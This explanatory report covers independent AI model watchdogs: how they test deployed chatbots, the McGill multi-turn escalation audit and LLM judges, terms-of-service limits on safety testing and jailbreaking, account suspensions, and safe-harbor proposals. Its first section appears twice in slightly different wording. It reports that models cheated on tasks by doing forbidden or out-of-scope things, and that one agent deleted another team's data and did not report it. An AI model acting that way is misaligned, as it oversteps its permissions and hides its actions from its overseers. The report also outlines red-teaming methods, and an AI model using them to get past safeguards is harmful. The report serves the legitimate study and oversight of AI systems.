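# Independence, access and funding of small AI model watchdogs

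## What do AI model watchdogs do, and what do they depend on?

An AI model watchdog is an organisation outside the AI companies that tests deployed models and publishes the results. A deployed model is one that its developer offers to customers or the public, either in an app or through a paid interface for programmers. Most of the models tested are large language models, the systems that write the answers in chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Watchdogs test for many kinds of behaviour, from giving wrong answers about voter registration to helping with self-harm. They tend to be small. A watchdog may be a few researchers at a university or charity, a start-up, or sometimes one person working alone. Watchdogs do not own the models, and they rent or borrow much of what they need to test them.

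One argument for watchdogs is that most safety data comes from the developers themselves, as Faisal notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). Rumman Chowdhury, then head of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, complained at a 2024 workshop that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). Steel, Owen and Bridgman make another argument, based on incentives, in *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026). Competition tends to correct over-caution, because a chatbot that refuses too much loses users to one that doesn't. But when a chatbot harms someone, the company rarely loses a customer, and often nobody else hears of it. Metaxa and Engler add in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (2026) that monitoring has to continue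 over time if policymakers and the public are to have a say in how AI affects politics.

### Who else tests models

Three other kinds of testers do similar work. One is a company's own testers, who can see the model's internals and test it before release, but their employer decides which of their findings to publish.

A government institute is separate from the companies and answers to the state. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, reported in July 2026 that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tasks by doing something out of scope or explicitly forbidden. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

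A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that assesses a company's models, often by agreement and before release. OpenAI describes three forms: independent evaluations of risk areas such as biosecurity, reviews of the company's own methods, and probing by subject experts. An embedded evaluator works under a closer version of this arrangement, with staff-like access inside the company. The agreement gives the evaluator early access on terms the company sets. Pre-release testers often share a single connection with a usage cap, and some now have days to test instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

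A watchdog can start work without an invitation by buying the product, and it can choose its own target, wording and timing. However, it can only start after the model has reached users, and it has no more standing than any other customer.

### Four current examples

The States United Democracy Center, an American nonprofit, measures whether chatbots send voters to their state's official election website. It tested the free tier of ChatGPT and the AI that accompanies Google Search because both are free and easy to reach. Users in six swing states collected nearly a thousand responses over two rounds, in 2025 and 2026, CyberScoop reports. They tested Google's AI under two conditions, in a private browsing session and through an account with a history of visiting election-sceptic sites. States United's *AI and Elections* concludes that the tools direct voters to the official source inconsistently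 in every condition tested.

Steel and colleagues at McGill University in Montreal tested whether four chatbot products would produce harmful content under pressure from a determined user. They took their list of harms from Bill C-34, a Canadian online-safety bill introduced in June 2026. In 145 of 420 attempts, the product generated the harmful content in full.

In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results with 17 benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) and reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures how often an AI agent cheats while doing an ordinary job. Faisal describes an agent that, when asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted something another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.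 Gray Swan's public testing is watchdog work, but the company also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It says it pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy.

SpeechMap, the volunteer project of the four, measures how often models agree to write contentious speech. A pseudonymous developer, xlr8harder, built it alone, according to AIM Research's *Grok Snaps ChatGPT Hides and One Hacker Logged It All*. By 2026 it had gathered 569,000 responses from 269 models, with all data and code open to anyone.

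### One monitoring run from start to finish

The McGill audit makes a good thread to follow, because the team described its procedure closely.

A run starts with the choice of a behaviour to test, which affects the result more than it may seem. Anthropic did very well in McGill's tests, where one of its models gave way to requests for harmful output in 2% of attempts through the programmers' interface. But it ranks 20th among companies on SpeechMap, because SpeechMap counts a refusal to write contentious speech as a failing. The two results are compatible, since declining to help with an overdose is different from declining to write a provocative essay, but either result alone would give a lopsided picture. Legal concerns also affect the choice of what to test. The McGill team narrowed its list of harms to ten specific outputs that it would try to obtain in English and French, and left out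 one of the bill's seven categories, child sexual abuse material, because of its legal status.

To produce the prompts, the team paired each harmful target with a harmless cover topic. A separate open-source model then played the user, starting with the cover topic and escalating turn by turn. This simulates somebody who knows a little about getting round refusals, so the results don't directly show how models respond to a person who simply asks. Watchdogs disagree about whether to publish their prompts. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of the data companies use to train future models, but this makes the test hard for outsiders to check. SpeechMap publishes everything, which let an outside group regrade its data with other models, but future models may end up being trained on its test items.

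Then the watchdog has to send the prompts, and this is where it depends most heavily on the companies. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), another nonprofit study of election answers, lists data collection as a separate stage between writing the prompts and establishing the right answers. There are two main ways to send prompts. One is the API, the paid interface through which a program sends requests to a company's model and receives answers. Requests for a given model go to a named address, its endpoint. The company charges for each token the model reads or writes, a token being a unit of text, often a word or part of one. Some providers offer snapshots, dated versions of a model that they say they will keep unchanged. The other way is through the app or website that ordinary people use. The McGill team used the apps through software that operates a browser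 as a person would.

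## What do AI model watchdogs do, and what do they depend on?

An AI model watchdog is an organisation outside the AI companies that tests deployed models and publishes the results. A model is deployed once its developer offers it to customers or the public, in an app or through a paid interface for programmers. Most of the models tested are large language models, which write the answers in chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Watchdogs test for many kinds of behaviour, such as giving wrong answers about voter registration or assisting with self-harm. They tend to be small. Some are a few researchers at a university or charity, some are start-ups, and some are one person working alone. They do not own the models, and they rent or borrow much of what they need to test them.

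One argument for AI model watchdogs is that most safety data comes from the developers themselves, as Faisal notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). Rumman Chowdhury, then head of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, complained at a 2024 workshop that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) argues from incentives. A chatbot that refuses too much loses users to one that doesn't, so competition tends to correct over-caution. But harming someone rarely loses a chatbot a customer, and often nobody else hears of the harm. Metaxa and Engler add in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (2026) that monitoring has to be continuous if policymakers and the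 public are to have a say in how AI affects politics.

### Who else tests models

Three other kinds of tester do similar work. A company's own testers can see the model's internals and test it before release, but their employer decides what the public learns.

A government institute is separate from the companies and answers to the state. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, reported in July 2026 that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tasks by doing something out of scope or explicitly forbidden. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

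A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that assesses a company's models, often before release and by agreement with the company. OpenAI describes three forms: independent evaluations of risk areas such as biosecurity, reviews of the company's own methods, and probing by subject experts. An embedded evaluator works more closely with the company and has staff-like access inside it. The agreement gives the evaluator early access, but on terms the company sets. Pre-release testers often have to share a single connection with a usage cap, which they quickly reach, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

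A watchdog can start work without an invitation because it can use the product like any other customer. It can pick its own target, wording and timing, but it can't begin until the model has reached users, and it has only a customer's standing.

### Four current examples

The States United Democracy Center, an American nonprofit, measures whether chatbots send voters to their state's official election website. It tested the free tier of ChatGPT and the AI that accompanies Google Search because both are free and easy to reach. According to CyberScoop, users in six swing states submitted the questions, and two rounds of testing, in 2025 and 2026, yielded nearly a thousand responses. For Google's AI, the testers compared responses in a private browsing session with responses to an account that had a history of visiting election-sceptic sites. States United's *AI and Elections* concludes that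 the tools direct voters to the official source inconsistently.

Steel and colleagues at McGill University in Montreal tested whether four chatbot products would produce harmful content under pressure from a determined user. They took their list of harms from Bill C-34, an online-safety bill that the Canadian government introduced in June 2026. The products generated the harmful content in full in 145 of 420 attempts.

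In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results with 17 benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) and reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures how often an AI agent cheats while doing an ordinary job. Faisal describes an agent that was asked to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted something another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan's public testing resembles a watchdog's work, and the company says it pays for those tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

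SpeechMap, the volunteer project of the four, measures how often models agree to write contentious speech. According to AIM Research's *Grok Snaps ChatGPT Hides and One Hacker Logged It All*, a developer using the alias xlr8harder built SpeechMap alone. By 2026 it had gathered 569,000 responses from 269 models, and all its data and code were public.

### One monitoring run from start to finish

The McGill audit makes a good thread to follow, because the team described its procedure closely.

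The run starts with the choice of a behaviour to test, which can strongly affect the result. Anthropic did very well in McGill's test, where one of its models produced the harmful output sought in only 2% of attempts. It ranks 20th among companies on SpeechMap, which marks models down for refusing to write contentious speech. The two results are compatible, since declining to help with an overdose and declining to write a provocative essay are different acts, but a reader who saw only one would get an incomplete view. The McGill team chose ten specific harmful outputs to try to obtain, in English and in French. It left out child sexual abuse material, one of the bill's seven categories, because of its legal status, so legal safety already matters when a team is choosing what to test.

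For each target, the team supplied a harmless cover topic. A separate open-source model then acted as the user, starting with that topic and escalating turn by turn. This simulates somebody who knows a little about getting round refusals, rather than a person who simply asks. Watchdogs differ in what they do with their prompts afterwards. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of the data on which companies train future models, but this makes the test hard for outsiders to check. SpeechMap publishes everything, which let an outside group regrade its data with other models, but public prompts may end up in the training data of the models being tested.

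The watchdog then sends the prompts, the step at which it depends most on the companies. One route is the API, the paid interface through which a program sends requests to a company's model and receives answers. Requests for a given model go to a named address on the API, called an endpoint. The company charges by the token, a unit of text that the model reads or writes, often a word or part of one. Some companies offer snapshots, dated versions of a model that they say they will keep unchanged. The other route is the app or website that ordinary people use, which the McGill team operated with browser-automation software.

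Either way, the watchdog has black-box access, which means it can send inputs and see outputs but can't see the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) or the company's systems. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) consider this too little to check many safety properties rigorously, though they grant that it depends on the property. Inputs and outputs are mostly enough to test whether an app will give a teenager overdose advice.

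At this point the watchdog needs permission, in the form of an account that the company leaves open, and then capacity and money. The McGill study used ten targets, two languages and three repeats, which makes 60 conversations for each system and 420 for all seven. If one treats the attempts as independent, a success rate of 62% from 60 attempts has a margin of error of roughly 12 points either way, so the team's figures for Google's Gemini, 62% through the API and 67% in the app, are statistically indistinguishable. More precise figures would need more conversations, each with several turns to pay for and grade. Sometimes a watchdog cannot get the access it needs. AlgorithmWatch, which studied chatbot answers about German state elections in 2024, was able to help improve the safeguards in Microsoft's Copilot, but barriers to data access greatly restricted its work on other chatbots.

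A watchdog also needs to know what it is testing. ChatGPT gave way in 62% of attempts through the API and 38% in the app. Steel and colleagues could not tell whether OpenAI's extra protections for the public or a difference in models explained the gap, because the app mostly served a smaller model than the one they had reached through the API, and sometimes a stronger one. They had also reached the API through a broker, OpenRouter, which may pass a request to the developer's own endpoint or to another host. Meta AI had no public API at the time, so they could not make the same comparison for that product.

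Watchdogs then grade the answers. Some questions have a right answer that can be looked up. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study of election answers for the nonprofit ISD-US, includes a separate "ground-truthing" step before coding the responses. Harmfulness is harder to look up, and large runs produce more text than a small team can read, so watchdogs often use another AI model as the judge. At McGill, the judge first decided whether the chatbot had refused. If it had not, the judge rated how convincing and how specific the answer was, each from 1 to 5. The team combined the ratings into a score between 0 and 1, kept the highest score in the conversation, and counted the attempt as a success if that score was at least 0.75, which meant at least 4 on both scales. The team chose a judge from a company it was not auditing, and human editors reviewed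 transcripts for errors.

To save money, SpeechMap changed the model it uses to judge other models' responses. Judging had taken perhaps a third of its spending. Replacing a 2024 snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-4o with xAI's Grok-4.1-fast cut the cost of judging one model from $9.91 to $0.66. SpeechMap also ranks both companies' models. It published a comparison of the two judges, which found that about 5% of all judgements changed, while the overall share of requests that models fulfilled barely moved, from 63.8% to 63.6%. Individual companies' scores could change more. Anthropic's fell from 42.9 to 39.3, although none of its models had changed. A watchdog that uses another company's model as its judge therefore depends on that model staying the same, as well as the model under test.

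Unlike a single study, monitoring means repeating all this later. States United has done two rounds, and Gray Swan runs its benchmarks on new releases. A second round is informative only if the watchdog knows whether it is testing the same model, and has either kept the prompts and grading the same or can correct for what changed. SpeechMap kept its old judgements for this purpose. The watchdog also has to still exist and have funding.

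The last step is publication, where watchdogs again need legal safety. The McGill team printed excerpts but blacked out the dose in a fictional overdose case that Gemini had completed. Speakers at the 2024 workshop asked for safe harbors, meaning promises or laws that protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits, account closure or both. Stanford HAI reports that Deb Raji, who has worked as an AI auditor, listed the lack of protection against retaliation as one of the obstacles. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said that when a flaw is in an API that many other products use, it is unclear whom the finder should tell.

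### Three conditions of independence

Adan and colleagues consider evaluators independent only if they can use their own judgement about methods and interpretation, and communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developers or from whoever supplies the infrastructure for the test. This requires more than not being paid by the tested company. The infrastructure covers computing power, access to the models, test data and tools, and the funding and agreements that keep them available. When a watchdog tests a model through an API, the developer is often also a main supplier.

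This freedom to judge and publish is the first condition. It depends on two others: the operational capability to run and repeat tests, and the institutional continuity to keep assessing over time. Adan and colleagues treat all three as necessary and stress that none can replace another.

SpeechMap shows that a watchdog can have freedom and the ability to run tests without being sure it can continue. It seems about as free as a watchdog can be. The post in which it adopted xAI's model as judge also announced that xAI had lost first place in its ranking. It can also run tests, and it regraded its whole collection when it changed judges. Its ability to keep going is much less secure. New models arrive every month, each one costs money to test, and the post about the new judge ends with a request for donations. If the donations stopped, the public would lose the record even though nobody had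 censored SpeechMap.

In the reverse case, a well-funded evaluator would have a multi-year contract with a developer, generous access and a permanent staff, but the contract would let the developer veto what the evaluator publishes. The evaluator could test whatever the contract covers for as long as it runs, but readers could not know which findings the developer had blocked.

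## Do companies' terms of service allow outside testing?

A watchdog that has no special agreement with a developer still accepts the developer's terms of service when it opens an account. This contract normally comes with a usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the product. Violating the policy breaches the contract. OpenAI has consumer terms for people who use ChatGPT, a services agreement for businesses and anyone who uses the API, and one usage policy for both groups. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers anyone who submits an input to the company's models, including through a cloud provider or reseller, so a watchdog can't avoid it by buying access elsewhere.

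OpenAI's rules don't make clear whether outside testing is allowed. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, forbid "unsolicited safety testing" but permit "model evaluation and benchmarking", and define neither phrase. The ban may be aimed at people who use ChatGPT to probe somebody else's systems, since the list of forbidden uses also covers hacking. But the next item on the list is "circumventing our safeguards", which suggests that OpenAI means tests of its own models. The permission for benchmarking appears in a passage about training rival models, so it may only mean that benchmarking doesn't count as training. The ban on unsolicited testing probably predates this version, because OpenAI's list of its November 2026 changes doesn't mention it.

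States United's questions about voting look like permitted evaluation on almost any reading of these rules. The McGill audit is harder to defend. OpenAI did not ask for it, the auditors pushed ChatGPT until its safeguards failed, and they requested material that the usage policy separately forbids.

### Clauses that can catch a watchdog

Bans on bypassing safeguards are common. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the consumer contract, forbid users to bypass "any protective measures or safety mitigations", and the API agreement uses nearly the same words. This is awkward for a safety watchdog, which often wants to test whether the safeguards hold. Someone who gets a dangerous answer by asking a plain question hasn't bypassed anything, but someone who gets it after ten turns of coaxing arguably has. A watchdog that keeps strictly to the clause can report only the failures that are easy to trigger,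 and may make a product look safer than it is against a determined user.

The rules on automated access differ between apps and APIs. ChatGPT users may not "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output". API customers normally send requests by program, and their agreement only forbids extracting data in ways the service doesn't permit. Anthropic's consumer terms similarly ban scraping but make an exception for people with an API key. However, results from the API may not hold for the app, as the McGill audit found with ChatGPT. The McGill team tested the app with browser-automation software, which the ChatGPT clause seems to forbid. States United had people submit its questions, which avoids the restriction on automation but takes many more people.

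Some tests need a false identity. OpenAI requires "accurate and complete information" at registration, so a watchdog that registered as a 14-year-old to see what ChatGPT tells teenagers would breach its terms. OpenAI also bars account holders from lending their accounts to others and API customers from transferring keys to a third party, so two small groups can't simply pool their access.

OpenAI's ban on reverse engineering could cover some black-box testing, because it forbids any attempt to discover the "underlying components" of the service, including its models and systems. Testers might breach it by trying to work out from the answers which model is behind the ChatGPT app, or by trying to extract the hidden instructions that a company puts in front of each conversation. The 2026 usage policy also forbids attempts to extract "protected reasoning" by getting round safeguards. The term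 presumably refers to the reasoning that a model produces before its answer, which OpenAI hides from users.

The usual ban on using a company's outputs to develop competing models can affect watchdogs, even though few of them build rival chatbots. Anthropic has also forbidden its commercial customers to support anyone else's attempt to build a competitor. OpenAI's 2026 policy prohibits customers from using its models to provide scores, labels or rankings for training a substitute, even if somebody else does the training, and the ban extends to outputs from an evaluation. A firm like Gray Swan, which sells private evaluations to developers alongside its public tests, would have to consider this ban if it used an OpenAI model for any of the grading. SpeechMap can't control who trains on the responses it publishes.

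Terms of service can also cause problems for watchdogs that build their own grading tools. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's API agreement lets customers train a classifier on outputs, for instance to sort answers into refusals and non-refusals, as long as they don't distribute it. A watchdog that published its classifier so that others could check its grades would lose this exception. It would then have to argue that a grading tool doesn't compete with OpenAI, which seems reasonable, but a small charity would want to avoid the dispute.

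OpenAI's terms are most permissive about publishing results. The company assigns its rights in the outputs to the customer, so a watchdog owns the answers it collects. Neither the consumer terms nor the API agreement bans publishing benchmark results, unlike some database vendors' licences. The API agreement does forbid public statements about the customer's relationship with OpenAI without written permission. A finding about a model isn't such a statement, but a cautious lawyer might question a published account of how the watchdog got its access.

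A company can enforce any of these clauses by closing the user's account. OpenAI may suspend or delete a consumer account if it determines that the user broke the rules, or that the use "could cause risk or harm" to OpenAI, its users or anyone else. It promises to make reasonable efforts to notify API customers before suspending them, but it can suspend them without notice where it reasonably needs to. Users who think OpenAI made a mistake can appeal to OpenAI.

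The rules will also probably change during a monitoring project that runs for several years. OpenAI's changelog records 14 revisions of its usage policy since February 2021. If a change to its terms materially hurts consumers, the company gives them 30 days' notice. Other changes apply as soon as it posts them.

### How the companies differ

Two research teams compared companies' terms in November 2025. Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, took the position of an EU consumer and studied six services: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, DeepSeek and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral. They gathered 21 documents and worked through 59 questions for each service. Two of the team's four annotators read each set of terms, and one annotator with experience of legal terms settled the 86 disagreements.

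All six companies made the user solely responsible for inputs and outputs, and all six reserved the right to suspend or terminate accounts for violations. None explained which violations would lead to a suspension and which to termination, so a watchdog can't work out beforehand how much it is risking. The companies did differ on some points that matter for testing. (Jailbreaking means getting a model to ignore its safeguards, usually with a specially written prompt.)

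| Service | Explicit ban on jailbreaking and reverse engineering | Ban on training models on outputs | Option of human involvement in decisions to close accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini (Google) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Le Chat (Mistral) | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| DeepSeek | Yes | No | Not mentioned |

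According to the study, Anthropic's terms allowed it to degrade the service for a user who broke the rules, but didn't explain what that meant. An earlier version of its *Usage Policy* mentioned throttling access. Degraded service could be worse for a watchdog than a closed account, because a watchdog that didn't notice might publish results that no other customer would get.

Mistral's terms prohibited customers from reporting a "serious incident" to an authority unless AI law required them to. Pandit and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act places the duty to report on companies that provide or deploy AI systems, and that Mistral's clause didn't distinguish those companies from ordinary consumers. Read literally, the clause would stop a watchdog from telling a regulator about something dangerous it found in Le Chat.

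The team argues that several common clauses, such as the right to change a service without notice, may be unfair under EU consumer law. They say DeepSeek's insistence that only Chinese law applies is plainly unfair. If regulators agreed, this would help people testing at home more than watchdog organisations, because EU consumer law protects consumers.

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) examines what five providers' terms mean for researchers, leaving out Microsoft and Mistral and adding xAI. The team, based mainly at the University of Bath, started with Anthropic's terms because they were the most detailed. They put each clause in a table, checked the other companies' terms against it, and added anything Anthropic's lacked. Anthropic's terms covered all 15 categories of restriction in the team's summary, OpenAI's covered 13, Google's 10, DeepSeek's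 8 and xAI's 7.

A shorter list doesn't mean more freedom to test. All five companies had rules against abusing their platforms, and abuse often included breaching guardrails. Davidson and colleagues conclude that independent research on how easily guardrails fail would be prohibited, despite its importance. A short, vague list also leaves more for the company to decide after the fact.

For Google, the answer depends on which documents one reads. Pandit and colleagues counted only documents that a company's terms name as part of the contract, and found no explicit ban on jailbreaking Gemini in them. Davidson and colleagues found terms for the Gemini API, wider terms for Google's APIs and a separate policy on prohibited uses of generative AI. They had difficulty telling which ones applied, and a watchdog that wants to follow Google's rules has the same difficulty.

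Much of the Bath study concerns people who use models as research tools, for example to detect emotion in social media posts, rather than people who test them. But some restrictions affect both groups. OpenAI forbids using its models to predict from someone's personal traits alone whether they will commit a crime, but a watchdog that wants to know whether ChatGPT would make such a prediction has to ask for one. Davidson and colleagues did not interview any researchers, so they inferred these effects from the terms rather than from reports of projects that people gave up.

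### Researchers who lost their accounts

It is harder to establish how often companies use these clauses against researchers. The main evidence is from Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), who reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. (Red teaming is attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) To their knowledge, four of the seven companies had suspended researchers' accounts during public-interest research: OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and, most often, Midjourney. The paper withholds most of the details to protect the people involved, so outsiders can't count the cases or judge whether a company had another reason for a suspension.

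The paper describes the case of the artist Reid Southen, one of its authors. Southen's tests found that Midjourney's image generator had what he called a "visual plagiarism problem", and Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. The paper notes that lost subscriptions quickly add up to hundreds of dollars, and that blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to start again. Such bans could end a watchdog's work on that company if it has only one bank card and one office email address.

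Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* makes the stronger claim that companies often block safety research through their terms or by suspending researchers who report flaws. But it is a policy brief on the same paper, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence. Ordinary customers' complaints about closed accounts aren't useful evidence either, since a company may have closed those accounts for spam, fraud or unpaid bills.

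Much testing goes ahead without trouble. Longpre and colleagues found that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax, and SpeechMap has built its large collection of responses. But a watchdog can't rely on this lasting. In its consumer terms, OpenAI reserves the right to enforce a rule later even if it hasn't done so before.

The uncertainty can change research even when nobody loses an account. Longpre and colleagues heard in informal discussions among people who test models that many wait to see what happens to whoever goes first, and that some choose milder subjects to avoid trouble. These discussions left out anyone the terms had deterred completely, as the paper acknowledges, so the true effect could be larger.

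### Whether courts would enforce the terms

Much of this might matter less if the terms turned out to be legally weak. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that many of them are. (Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, also worked on the safe harbor paper. Lemley is a law professor at Stanford.)

A copyright licence works only if the licensor owns something that other people need permission to copy, and Henderson and Lemley argue that AI companies probably own no copyright in what their models write, and perhaps none in the model weights. A company could fall back on contract law, but under a doctrine called preemption, some American courts refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying something that copyright law leaves free. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it, and someone who downloads SpeechMap's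 published answers has made no agreement about them with the companies whose models wrote them. Henderson and Lemley think computer-crime and copyright statutes would give the companies only limited help. They also observe that no developer had yet sued for damages or an injunction under its terms, and that the only enforcement anyone had tried was suspending accounts.

This argument seems most convincing for restrictions on what people do with outputs, such as the ban on using them to train competing models. It is less convincing for the clauses that worry watchdogs most, which concern how people use the service. Henderson and Lemley themselves note that the law treats copying unprotected information differently from getting access to it.

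A bigger reason for watchdogs not to take too much comfort from the argument is that a company can close a tester's account without proving to a judge that the tester broke its rules. The watchdog would then have to bring a claim against the company. In the United States, a ChatGPT user would normally have to take that claim to arbitration, a private process that replaces a court case. OpenAI caps its liability at $100 or what the user paid for the service over the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Someone who tested the free version could therefore recover at most $100, which would not make up for a gap in a monitoring record. OpenAI, however, keeps the right to ask a court for an order to stop "unauthorized use or abuse" of its services.

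Henderson and Lemley advise developers to rely less on legal terms and more on technical measures. This may well help prevent misuse, but it could leave watchdogs worse off. A filter or an automatic suspension takes effect immediately, before a watchdog can argue that the underlying rule is unenforceable.

### Why companies write strict terms

Developers may be unable to tell a watchdog from an attacker, because both may send the same request for overdose instructions and the company sees only the request. Henderson and Lemley have doubts about the terms, but they accept that developers have few other tools. The safeguards trained into models break easily. In one experiment they cite, less than a dollar's worth of customisation through OpenAI's own interface removed ChatGPT's safeguards. Developers also cannot recognise some misuse from the text, because a phishing email can look identical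 to a harmless one. OpenAI has also found foreign adversaries using its systems for disinformation campaigns.

Companies also worry about copying, because a developer with enough outputs from one model can train another to imitate it. OpenAI says it bans this for safety reasons, since the new model may pick up the old one's capabilities without its safeguards. Henderson and Lemley think self-interest also plays a part, because companies that trained their models on other people's content want to stop rivals from doing the same to them.

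The copying argument does little to justify a ban on uninvited safety tests, because nobody can copy a model from a test result published as a percentage. The misuse argument is stronger, but it depends on companies enforcing their terms. Davidson and colleagues report that in January 2026 people were using xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of women and children. The images of children broke xAI's terms, and the company had said it would suspend the users responsible, but the images kept appearing.

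### Safe harbors

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises. A legal safe harbor is a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbor is a promise to make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith researchers' accounts, to offer a transparent appeal, and to reinstate anyone wrongly suspended. Companies have closed accounts but have not sued under their terms, so the technical promise addresses the more likely threat.

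Both promises would cover research on any behaviour that the usage policy forbids. At the time, several companies already had safe harbors for traditional security research, such as looking for ways to break into accounts, but most of these didn't extend to jailbreaks or hateful output. Meta and Anthropic also kept "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues considered it essential that someone other than the company make that decision. In return, researchers would have to report vulnerabilities promptly, avoid harming users, and usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days if the company asked for this in its rules.

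The difficult part is telling researchers from attackers, and the paper suggests two ways to do it. Universities or nonprofits could vet researchers beforehand and give them traceable API keys. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers who wanted Meta's social media data. This spares the company the vetting, but the company could still choose a handful of partners and leave out its critics. Alternatively, researchers who are suspended could appeal to an independent reviewer, who would judge their conduct afterwards. Anyone could appeal, including a volunteer with no institution, but a watchdog may be without access while it waits. A watchdog that tests monthly could miss a month or two even if it wins.

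Davidson and colleagues suggest adding a standard "Research Use" addendum to companies' terms, modelled on academic software licences. It would explicitly permit genuine research with ethical oversight, including research on sensitive topics. This would suit a university team like McGill's, but it is less clear how SpeechMap's lone developer would arrange the oversight.

After reading an early draft of the safe harbor paper, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues thought it was still unclear what those terms included. OpenAI has since started a bug bounty that pays outsiders for reporting safety and misuse problems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty program*, a problem qualifies only if it is consistently reproducible, could let an attacker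 cause material harm, and has a clear remedy. These conditions suit a researcher who has found one serious flaw, but a watchdog that finds a chatbot fails in some share of attempts has no single flaw to report and may have no remedy to offer.

The 2026 usage policy also allows OpenAI to grant specific partners exceptions, case by case, for uses it considers beneficial. An exception may require written terms and covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. A watchdog with an exception would know what testing it was allowed to do, but it would be working by agreement with the company, much as a third-party evaluator does.

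### HackerOne's model statement

A company that wants to promise more can adopt the ready-made *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* from HackerOne, which runs programmes through which outsiders report flaws to companies. A company that adopts the statement declares good-faith AI research to be authorised and exempts it from any part of its terms of service or usage policy that would get in the way. The company also agrees not to sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical protections on the system in question. If somebody else takes the researcher to court, the company will, on request, take steps to make it known that the research was in good faith.

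These commitments cover only research on the company's own systems that the researcher reports to the company while its programme is active. Security researchers normally report their findings to the company. A watchdog mainly wants to inform the public, but to be covered it would also have to report to the company. The text sets no date after which the researcher may publish, and the company can end the programme.

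The definition of good faith covers research into any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", including those unrelated to security. The researcher has to work in a way designed to avoid harm and use the findings primarily to promote the safety or security of the system or its users. McGill's audit would probably qualify, but SpeechMap might not, because a model that refuses too much can still be safe. HackerOne also gives examples of conduct that may fall outside the definition, such as withholding findings until someone pays for them or copying a system to build a competitor.

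The statement's largest omission, compared with the 2024 proposal, concerns accounts. Exempting research from the terms removes the usual ground for suspension, but the company doesn't promise to keep an account open, hear an appeal or restore access. An automated system could still flag and close a researcher's account. The company also doesn't specify who decides whether research was in good faith, and only advises researchers to ask beforehand if they are unsure.

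A company can waive only its own rights. HackerOne's text therefore states that a company adopting it can't authorise research on other companies' AI systems or bind third parties. This is a problem for watchdogs that reach a model through another company's service, as the McGill team did with OpenRouter. OpenRouter's *Red Teaming* requires researchers to get approval by email before adversarial testing, and warns that unapproved testing can lead to a ban across the whole platform. A promise from OpenAI alone would not have protected the team's account there. Since November 2026, services that resell direct access to OpenAI's models have also needed OpenAI's approval, which gives them their own reason to be strict with testers.

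## What legal risks remain beyond a closed account?

A company can close a watchdog's account on its own authority, but anyone who wants damages, a conviction or the watchdog's files must go through the legal system. In the United States, the main legal routes differ in who can use them and what that person has to show.

| Route | Who can take it | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The tested company | The tester accepted the terms, broke them and caused a loss |
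| Defamation | The tested company | The watchdog published a false and damaging statement of fact. A public figure must also show that the watchdog knew it was false or was reckless about the truth |
| Computer crime | Federal prosecutors, or a company that has usually lost at least $5,000 | The tester intentionally got into a computer, or part of one, without permission |
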